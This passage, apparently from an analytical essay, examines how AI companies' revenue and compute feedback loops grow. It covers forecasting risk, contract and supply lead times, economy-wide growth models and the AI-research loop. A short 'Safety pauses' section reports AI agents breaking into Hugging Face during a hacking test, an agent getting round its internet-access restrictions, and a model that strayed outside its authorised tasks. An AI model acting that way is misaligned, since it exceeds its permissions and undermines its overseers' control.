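When the gain is below 1, the lag doesn't change the company's long-run growth rate. In the earlier example, a company with a gain of 0.5 rents chips that get 1.4 times cheaper each year. With one-year rounds, its compute growth settles at about twofold a year. With two-year rounds, chips get 1.96 times cheaper each round and the loop squares that factor, so compute growth settles at 3.84-fold per round, or again about twofold a year. The longer lag slows the approach to this rate, because the gap between current and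 long-run growth (in logs) halves every two years instead of every year.

A long lag therefore matters most when a company's feedback loop is strong or its growth is far from its steady rate. It matters less when the loop is weak and mostly amplifies gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms, because those gains continue while the company waits for new compute.

### Ordering before the revenue exists

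A company whose revenue triples every year earns 5.2 times as much 18 months after ordering chips as it did when it ordered them. If it ordered only what it could afford at the time, it would have far too few when they arrived. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it has to base its orders on a forecast.

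Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the danger of overestimating future revenue in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

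Larger forecasting errors would leave a much bigger shortfall. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei's example is extreme in that it commits all of the expected revenue to compute, leaving no room for error. A company that planned to spend 58% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, would have more room. But if it ordered enough compute for tenfold growth in one year and revenue grew only fivefold, its compute bill would still be 116% of its revenue.

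He chose to order less than the trend implied and accept that Anthropic might be unable to serve everyone. Fortune (2026) notes that he also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly. This criticism serves Anthropic's interests because it had bought less than its competitors, but his arithmetic doesn't depend on what they were doing.

Errors in forecasting demand also change how much compute goes to research. In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It expects to use half for research and half to serve customers, who would pay $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion of service, serving them takes $30 billion of compute, which leaves $70 billion for research, but the company loses $10 billion. If they want $210 billion, the company makes a profit of $110 billion but has only $30 billion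 of compute left for research.

A company that overestimates demand can partly make up for the mistake by using the spare chips to improve its next model. Amodei thinks the benefit is limited, since each extra dollar of research compute adds less than the one before. A company that underestimates demand earns more at first but may have a weaker model to sell later.

Anthropic planned too little computing capacity for early 2026. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in May 2026 that, according to Amodei, revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. At those annual rates, usage would have grown 3.0-fold over the three months instead of 1.8-fold, ending the quarter about two-thirds higher than planned.

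Second Thoughts describes tighter usage limits and frequent outages at Anthropic in the spring. At least three times, attempts to free up computing capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse, and one of those problems lasted more than a month. Because of the shortage, Anthropic lost some of the quality it had already paid to develop, as well as the customers it couldn't serve.

An AI company could avoid part of the delay by paying more for short-term compute. Short-term compute was a primary driver of Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If that compute cost twice as much as capacity under a multi-year contract, ordering the same amount in advance would have saved $2.5 billion and given Anthropic an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

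Paying double for compute can still be worthwhile if it arrives sooner. Suppose that at the normal price, each round of reinvestment triples a company's compute but takes 18 months, which is annual growth of about 2.1-fold. At double the price, each round increases compute only 1.5-fold, but if a round takes six months, annual growth is 2.25-fold. This works only while finished data centres are available to rent, and large buyers would soon push the price up further.

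### When the revenue is late

Ordering compute early is riskier under a take-or-pay contract, which requires the buyer to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80% of the commitments in an earlier draft of the prospectus were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google, it has to pay the difference. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a similar clause in the Amazon contract, which runs until 2036.

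If revenue growth starts a year late, Halden, the invented AI company, can't cover its compute contracts from revenue. It has $18 billion of revenue and expects that to triple each year, so it signs take-or-pay contracts for compute worth 60% of expected revenue, which is $32.4 billion next year and $97.2 billion the year after. With the delay, revenue is only $18 billion and then $54 billion, leaving Halden short by $14.4 billion in the first year and $43.2 billion in the second, before paying any staff. The delay becomes obvious about six months into the first year, but a company that orders 18 months ahead has already signed for both years by then.

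Halden might rent its spare chips to someone else, as xAI did with Colossus. That works well during a shortage, but if AI demand arrived late across the industry, many companies would try to rent out chips at once. Google's specialised chips are also harder to rent out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, according to Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic's largest lease is for Google's chips, supplied by Broadcom.

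Late revenue would also make Anthropic's borrowing more expensive. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. On the full $42 billion, yearly interest would rise from about $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion at a time when Anthropic was short of money for new compute.

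Chips can arrive late, as can revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) treats both delays as part of the same risk, because Anthropic has to match capacity and demand without controlling when either arrives. Contracts protect Anthropic better against late chips than against late customers. For example, Nscale, a data-centre company, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware. But Anthropic still loses the sales that the missing chips would have supported. Late chips can also delay outside funding, since Amazon will release up to $15 billion of financing in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

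Investors can cover a funding gap if they are still willing to when it appears. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock market fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing there in November. The listing still succeeded, but a company that planned to sell shares 18 months after ordering its chips would be taking a much bigger risk that investors would be unwilling to buy.

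### Why lead times may get longer

Epoch AI argues that the lag grows with the size of the project. A company buying $30 million to $1 billion of chips waits about six months for them. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it may need a new power plant, which adds years. At around $300 billion, the chip industry might have to build new factories, which takes four to five years. On these estimates, every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times.

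Epoch AI expects these delays to slow growth because investors are uncertain about the returns. They will put in some money, wait to see how much the resulting product earns, and only then pay for the next step. The longer each step takes to build, the longer they have to wait before deciding whether to fund the next one.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The lag formula gives a similar answer if a round takes one year at first and then one year longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Growth would then slow from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year after the first tenfold increase, and reaching a trillion dollars would take about ten years instead of five.

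The size of the delay is uncertain in Epoch AI's own account. Near the end, Epoch AI uses 8 months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says that 4 months is plausible. By the same calculation, the trillion dollars would arrive about three years late at 8 months per tenfold increase, or about a year and a half late at 4 months.

Slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because companies need compute to test new ideas. In a model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, but that would leave fewer for other work.

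The argument assumes that investors wait for results, and so far they haven't waited long. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. When companies order ahead like this, a longer lead time need not slow the loop, but they must forecast further ahead. A company that thinks its revenue will grow between twofold and fivefold a year has to allow for 2 to 5 times its present revenue after one year and 8 to 125 times after three. Few boards or lenders would commit to the top of that range, so longer lead times probably still hold back investment even when nobody requires the last project to show a profit first.

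Epoch AI objects that better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, might let investors estimate returns before a product is on sale. Merali's experiments are an early attempt to find such laws, but their results are too imprecise to guide an investment this large. Epoch AI also suggests that companies might apply for permits before they have raised the money, or build a large site in phases and use the first buildings while work on the others continues.

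Colossus is the best evidence that lead times can shrink, since a comparable project would normally take one to two years. But one fast project doesn't show that the whole industry could build that fast, and larger projects can take much longer. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. Robots and AI-designed construction plans might eventually speed up building, but they would do little for companies before broad automation.

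### Shortages of memory and electricity

AI's supply of chips has grown quickly partly because manufacturers could switch factories from other products. Second Thoughts points out that there is less and less capacity left to switch for memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. It cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If AI reached 69%, taking all the capacity used for laptops, phones and other products would increase its supply by only 45%. After that, growth would have to come from new capacity or from chips that need less memory. If memory factories take about as long to expand as other chip factories, capacity ordered at the end of 2026 would not add supply until late 2028.

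Chipmakers have reasons to expand cautiously. According to Cahn in December 2025, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. An AI company can sign a contract for chips that nobody yet has the capacity to make, but it can't force TSMC to build the factory. TSMC would be left with unused capacity if AI demand fell short of expectations.

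Rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced four years earlier, had been falling but began to rise sharply in the first half of 2026, a sign of how tight supply had become. The increase makes compute more expensive for a company that needs more immediately, but helps one that signed a long contract at the old price.

A company that can pay for more compute may still find suppliers unwilling to sell it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. Smaller suppliers may be unable to deliver the capacity they have contracted to provide. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* describes a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that some contracted capacity might not arrive if its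 partners can't raise the money to buy chips.

Finished buildings also need electricity. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and connecting to the existing grid can require new lines and equipment. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Better rules might shorten the wait, but not for projects held up by shortages of transformers or electricians.

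Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that its data centres need. This might persuade a utility to start sooner, but it won't necessarily overcome the permit delays, legal challenges and supply-chain problems that UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* lists among the risks in the prospectus. Such delays could leave new AI chips ageing without earning anything. Cahn suggested that the first sign of delays would be companies storing these chips in warehouses.

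### Safety pauses

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training while they had working chips and plenty of money. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused some higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

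OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. This time the pause covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

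More chips wouldn't have ended these pauses, because the companies were waiting to understand a failure and fix it. Money can help by paying for more safety researchers or better monitoring, but a company can't know in advance how long the repair will take, and it must keep paying for compute in the meantime. If a company of Anthropic's size left two-thirds of its compute idle for two weeks, it would waste about $1 billion at the third-quarter rate. A pause probably costs less than that, since the company can often use the chips to serve customers or run experiments that don't carry the same risk.

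A short pause has little effect on the speed of the loop. If compute triples every round and a round takes two years, adding two months lowers annual growth from 1.73-fold to 1.66-fold. The commercial effect could be larger. Epoch AI estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by an average of four months, and a two-month delay would use up half of that lead. Companies may therefore be reluctant to pause for long while their rivals continue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown by Anthropic alone, even though Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. If all the leading companies paused together, none would lose ground to the others, but each would have a longer build lag.

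## One company's reinvestment compared with the whole economy's

An AI company that never had to wait for a data centre would still have to find its customers, chips and staff in an economy that grows by only a few percent a year. The revenue loop reinvests one company's sales, while a larger loop would reinvest the output of a whole economy in which AI does the work. In that larger loop, machines would produce goods and services, people would save part of the income, and their savings would pay for more machines, including AI chips. A company can have a loop gain close to 1 even if the gain for the economy as a whole is about a third.

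### Why saving fades while people do the work

Economists often describe an economy's output, *Y*, with the formula

*Y* = *B* × *K*<sup>α</sup> × *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *K* is capital, such as machines, buildings and chips, *L* is the number of workers, and *B* measures how good the technology is. The exponent α is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

If α is 0.35, doubling capital raises output by only 27%, because the same people are working with twice as many machines. Doubling the number of workers as well would double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. But as 80,000 Hours points out, a country can reinvest its output in factories and equipment but not in more workers.

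Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year with $300 billion of capital. Each year it invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out. In the first year it buys $25 billion of new capital, of which $15 billion replaces what wore out, so its capital grows by 3.3%. If its workers and technology stay the same, growth then fades towards zero as capital approaches 2.2 times its original amount, and output ends up only 32% higher. Here 1% more capital raises the next purchases of capital by 0.35%, far below the 1% threshold.

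Machines that could do every job would remove this limit. Savings could then buy workers too, in the form of robots and AI systems, so twice the capital would produce twice the output. The exponent on capital would be 1, and growth would hold steady:

growth = (share of output saved × output per dollar of capital) − share of capital that wears out

In the example, a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, so growth would stay at 3.3%. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar would have to produce $1.40 a year, which a cheap general-purpose robot might do. 80,000 Hours reports that in a standard growth model, output grows by 30% a year if such a robot costs less than $10,000, about two months' pay for the average US employee.

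Growth would keep accelerating if the machines also did research. Doubling their number would then more than double output, because each machine would also be using better technology. 80,000 Hours adds that most economists who model AI implicitly treat it as a tool that people use, so in their models doubling the machines produces well under twice the output. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about whether machines will ever replace people in nearly every task, rather than what would happen if they did.

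### What a single company can do

A company can overcome a shortage of workers without robots by hiring people from other employers. It can also outbid other customers for chips. While it is small, this hardly changes wages or chip prices. If it doubles its staff, chips and offices, it can do about twice as much work, or more if its models also improve. The main limit on its gain is then what customers will pay for the extra work.

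It can also take customers from rivals. Suppose that when Halden, the invented AI company, has 1% more compute, its existing customers spend 0.4% more. Suppose it also wins customers from rivals who add 0.6 × (1 − σ)% to its revenue, where σ is Halden's share of the market. (The more of the market Halden has, the fewer customers are left to win.) With a constant reinvestment share and constant chip prices,

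θ = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − σ)

Halden's loop gain is 0.94 when it has a tenth of the market, 0.8 when it has a third and 0.6 when it has two-thirds. The gain would be 0.4 if Halden had the whole market.

If every company added 1% more compute at once, the customers they took from one another would cancel out, so the industry's gain could also be only 0.4 even if each company adding compute by itself would have a gain of 0.94. These numbers are invented, but some of the fastest growth in 2026 did come from taking competitors' customers. Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined revenue doubled to about 62%, which is too high to double again.

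When companies all expand at once, they also push up the price of chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a paper on a model of AI and the world economy, bases the extra cost on how much compute the world adds in a year compared with what it already has. With simple values in the paper's formula, adding half the existing stock costs 25% more per unit than a small purchase, and adding twice the existing stock costs 100% more. Epoch AI assumes that costs rise more steeply than this. With the same simple values, a company with 1% of the world's compute would raise the cost by about one percentage point if it tripled its own compute, while a company with half the world's compute would raise it by about 50 points if it did the same.

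Over several decades, however, higher spending by the whole industry has made compute much cheaper. According to an 80,000 Hours essay, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. The essay summarises this as a fivefold increase in computing power for each doubling of investment, but its figures imply about 27-fold. That is closer to Forethought's estimate that each doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, or 32-fold.

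These returns are large enough to outweigh a temporary rise in chip prices, but they arrived over 40 years and went to everyone who bought chips. An AI company that doubles its chip order this year can't expect to receive them in time for its next model, and if they do arrive, its rivals will get them too.

### How long a company can raise its share of compute

The leading AI companies can still grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. With xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still less than half.

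The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable of these because the company publishes the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. The worldwide range depends on how long buyers take to install new chips. Google's and Meta's labs are harder to measure because their parent companies also rent AI chips to cloud customers and use them to choose what people see in their feeds. Smaller AI developers and companies that run open-weight models use many of the remaining chips.

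OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of OpenAI's growth would have happened even if its share of the world's supply had stayed constant, and the rest came from its rising share.

A rising share still can't continue for many years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. If a company's compute grows fivefold a year, its share rises by a factor of 5/3.3, or about 1.5, each year. The time it takes to reach half of the world's compute is

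years = ln(0.5 / starting share) / ln(5 / 3.3)

The table also shows the result for the slower rates in Epoch AI's illustration, where the leading companies' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold.

| Starting share | Years to half at 5-fold and 3.3-fold | Years to half at 4-fold and 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 3.2 |

If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and grew at the faster rates, they would have half of it in early 2028. Growth would probably get difficult before then. At these rates, a group with a 20% share takes 35% of all the compute that the world adds in the next year, and a group with a 50% share takes 87%. At a share of about 58%, it needs all the compute added in the next year. To keep growing fivefold a year after that, it would have to take over chips that other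 companies are already using.

The leading companies' compute could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even though chips are getting cheaper. In 2026 that spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and using up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

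If annual spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about a sixth of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect AI progress to stop otherwise. Even with a flat budget, the world could keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and companies could keep training new models. But the growth of a leading company's compute would depend much more on the wider economy than it does now.

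### GATE's loop through the whole economy

GATE shows how the economy could support much larger investments. In the model, money goes round the loop in five steps:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software.
2. Chips and software together provide effective compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, but better hardware improves only new chips. About 30% of the stock wears out or goes out of date each year.
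3. The economy divides its effective compute between training and inference. Training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and inference determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
4. Digital workers, people and other capital produce the economy's output.
5. People consume some of that output and invest the rest, partly in more compute.

The share of tasks AI can do stays at its current level until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises logarithmically. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks until AI can do them all. For example, if AI could already do 10% of tasks and full automation required 4.5 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, each tenfold increase would add 20 percentage points.

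A logarithmic link needn't make growth fade here, because each newly automated task can raise output more than the last. In GATE, tasks depend on one another, so the work that still needs people can limit the whole economy's output even when AI work is almost free. A standard formula, with GATE's usual setting for how well tasks substitute for one another, gives the largest possible gains, which assume AI does an unlimited amount of every task it can do. Automating 30% of tasks would multiply the economy's effective labour by at most 2.5, automating half by 5.8, and automating 90% by nearly 350. These figures also assume that displaced workers move to other tasks. If they couldn't, the first two would be only 1.7 and 2.9.

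Growth can be very fast while the automated share is rising, but it would slow if automation stopped at 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output in the GATE model grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and by more than 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50% to 70%. They were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation.

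In the same simulations, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner could be worth a huge amount. Actual spending was only approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

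Three changes might make the model more realistic. Allowing for benefits of research that developers can't capture barely changed initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how much work AI would ever be able to do cut initial investment from 24% of world output to 15%. With both of these changes, and a third that prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks, the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation.

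Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower, but they take the gap as some evidence that the world underinvests in AI. That inference seems weak. Investors may know about obstacles that GATE leaves out, and Potlogea and Ho mention several possible ones, including slow adoption, the difficulty of robotics and future regulation. Other critics think its projections are too conservative, because it leaves out productivity growth outside AI and the possibility of AI improving its own software extremely quickly. Because the optimal investment in GATE is around 25 times the actual level, the model is more useful for understanding how the links in the feedback loop fit together than for predicting dates.

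GATE would also be a poor model of a single company. In GATE, an imaginary social planner chooses the investment that makes everyone's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The planner counts all the benefits of AI, while a company can count only its revenue, which will usually be less than the wages its models could replace. The planner can also invest a quarter of world output years before the benefits arrive, but a company would have to persuade investors to pay for that.

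A company can keep only part of the value it creates without lowering its loop gain. If it always kept a tenth, it would have less money than the planner, but 1% more value would still bring it 1% more revenue. Its gain would be lower only if its share fell as it grew, for instance because competition got fiercer.

Epoch AI also left competition and market structure out of GATE to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about them. Nobody in the model has to cut prices to match a competitor, which makes the feedback loop look too strong for a single company. Nobody can grow by taking a competitor's customers either, which makes the loop look too weak for a small company. GATE's growth rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on an AI company's revenue growth.

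### Research that spreads between industries

Davidson and colleagues model an economy as a network of sectors in which progress in one helps research in others. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, for example, and better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research.

Each link has an elasticity, and a grid of these elasticities describes the network. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates by itself if a single number calculated from the grid, its dominant eigenvalue, is greater than 1. The eigenvalue plays the same role as the loop gain in a model with one loop.

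An invented example with two sectors shows how this works:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chips improve faster by | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Alone, each sector has a gain of 0.6, so its growth would fade. But if both technologies are 1% better, software improves 1.1% faster and chips improve 1% faster. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 1.05, so together the two sectors can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. If both links between the sectors were 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would fade.

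Davidson and colleagues run a simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that combines full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth on a definite date, within six years. As with Ord's equation, the infinity indicates extremely fast growth in the model and isn't a realistic prediction. They also find that the singularity can still occur while there are tasks AI can't yet do, if automation spreads quickly enough.

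In this model, explosive growth could therefore begin while people still do nearly all the work outside software research, which makes the model relevant to the years before broad automation. But the simulation starts by assuming that AI has already replaced people in one whole field of research, so it doesn't show that today's revenue could lead to the same outcome.

An AI company owns only part of such a network. If OpenAI's models help Nvidia design a better chip, Nvidia can also sell the chip to Anthropic and Google, and may keep much of the benefit by charging more. Higher output elsewhere in the economy pays for other companies' research, and OpenAI receives none of that money unless it sells more or raises funds. A single company's feedback gain could therefore be, say, 0.6 even if the whole network's was above 1.

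A company whose loop has a gain of 0.6 might still grow at an increasing rate, because the loop multiplies the effect of outside trends by 2.5. If progress elsewhere in the network made chips cheaper at an ever faster rate, the company's compute would also grow ever faster. The acceleration would come mostly from the network, but the company's accounts could make its own revenue loop look much stronger than it was.

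### AI and robots that build chips

The revenue loop and the economy's loop would merge if AI and robots could produce chips without human labour. Forethought describes a chip production loop in which robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and AI trained on the new chips then designs better robots.

Some of the money now spent on chips raises prices instead of output, because the supply chain depends on a limited number of skilled people and specialised machines. If robots did the work, that money could also pay for more robots to build factories. Twice as many robots could build about twice as many new robots, and better robot technology would raise output further. The exponent on capital in chip production would then be at least 1, as long as raw materials and energy didn't run short.

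Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that this loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, compared with about 50% for AI that improves software. The estimate is very rough, applies only once the loop is fully automated, and ignores human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought also thinks that chip production could increase about 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth.

The chip production loop is the slowest of the loops that Forethought considers, because new chip factories take years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate it last, since it requires advanced robots and a very wide range of physical work. AI that helps design better chips needs no robots and could have an effect sooner, though chipmakers would still need many months to adapt their factories and produce the new designs in quantity.

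If robots never become good enough, 80,000 Hours expects the economic loop to stop when extra thinking is no longer worth much. By then, everyone might have plenty of AI advice, and another chip would earn less than it cost to make. Capable robots could carry out that advice, which would make more chips useful.

An AI company that owned the robots and the chip factories could reinvest its revenue in every stage of production. Its feedback loop would then be a large part of the economy's, and it would no longer depend on outside suppliers to expand. If it instead bought chips from automated suppliers, its rivals could buy them too, and competition would still limit how much of the extra output became its revenue.

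## The revenue loop compared with AI speeding up AI research

An AI company can use its own models to write training code, run experiments and look for better algorithms, so that each model helps to build the next. It doesn't need robots or chip factories to do this. This research loop differs from the revenue loop in several ways.

| | Revenue loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|
| What feeds back | Money, which buys chips | AI labour, which finds better algorithms |
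| Length of a round | Months with rented chips, over two years with a new data centre | About three months if it takes a new training run, less for some improvements to code |
| Main limits | Customers' budgets, competition, chip supply | Harder ideas, compute for experiments, human judgement |
| Does it need customers? | Yes | No, but someone has to pay for the chips |

The research loop could be much faster because its rounds are shorter. If each round multiplied progress by 1.5, three-month rounds would multiply it by about 5 in a year, while two-year rounds would multiply it by only about 1.2.

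### Three channels that add up

Cunningham and colleagues put both loops into one condition. If "output" means a single company's revenue, its growth keeps speeding up without outside help when

(*f* × *a*) / *d* + *v* × *t* + (*v* × *a* × *e*) / *d* > 1

All the letters except *d* are elasticities:

- *f* is how much faster algorithms improve when models are 1% more capable.
- *a* is how much more capable a model is when its algorithms are 1% better.
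- *v* is how much more revenue a 1% more capable model earns.
- *t* is how much more capable a model is with 1% more training compute and data.
- *e* is how much faster algorithms improve with 1% more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

The remaining letter, *d*, measures how quickly research gets harder as algorithms improve. If *d* were zero, a constant research effort would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. The condition assumes *d* is above zero, so researchers have to keep increasing their effort to maintain that pace.

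The first term is the research loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model that finds further improvements faster. In the second term, a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third term, revenue pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. The third term applies even if AI does no research, because human researchers also need compute for their experiments.

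Suppose *f* is 0.7, *a* and *t* are 0.35, *v* is 1, *e* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5.

| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.7 × 0.35 / 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Revenue, through training compute and data | 1 × 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Revenue, through experiments and AI researchers | 1 × 0.35 × 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Total | | 1.12 |

If customers wouldn't pay more for better models, *v* would be zero and only the 0.49 from research would remain. If AI were useless for research, *f* would be zero and the two revenue channels would add up to 0.63. Growth would fade in either case, but it accelerates when both loops are running.

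### Is the research loop strong enough by itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research channel. They rewrite it as the product of three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort has also grown about threefold a year, so 1% more effort eventually goes with about 1% better algorithms. The return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
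2. **The extra research effort from each ECI point.** Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. This quantity is the unknown.
3. **The ECI points gained from better algorithms.** They use 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm, which is about 15 points for a tenfold improvement.

The channel's strength exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

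To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. They assume that the older model hardly helped researchers and that the newer one made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. Productivity therefore rose by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point, which gives the research channel a strength of about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken a 12-fold productivity gain over the same 16 points.

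The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks the true number was somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would imply 2% to 4% per point.

Much of research also depends on compute, so making researchers four times as productive speeds it up less than fourfold. One estimate in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling researchers' productivity raises total effort to only 1.6 times its previous level, a gain of about 3% per ECI point. The research channel's strength would then be about 0.19.

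But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If the ECI rose at 15 points a year during the seven months in which the gain reported by Anthropic's staff went from 1.25-fold to fourfold, each point added about 13%, close to the threshold. The surveys aren't directly comparable, so this illustrates how fast the gain per point could be changing and isn't an estimate of its current value.

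The threshold is no more certain. The same paper's estimates of algorithmic progress go up to tenfold a year. Progress that fast would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the threshold rises to 23% if a tenfold improvement is worth only about 10 ECI points, as in Meta's Llama families. It would also rise if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

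Two of the paper's co-authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

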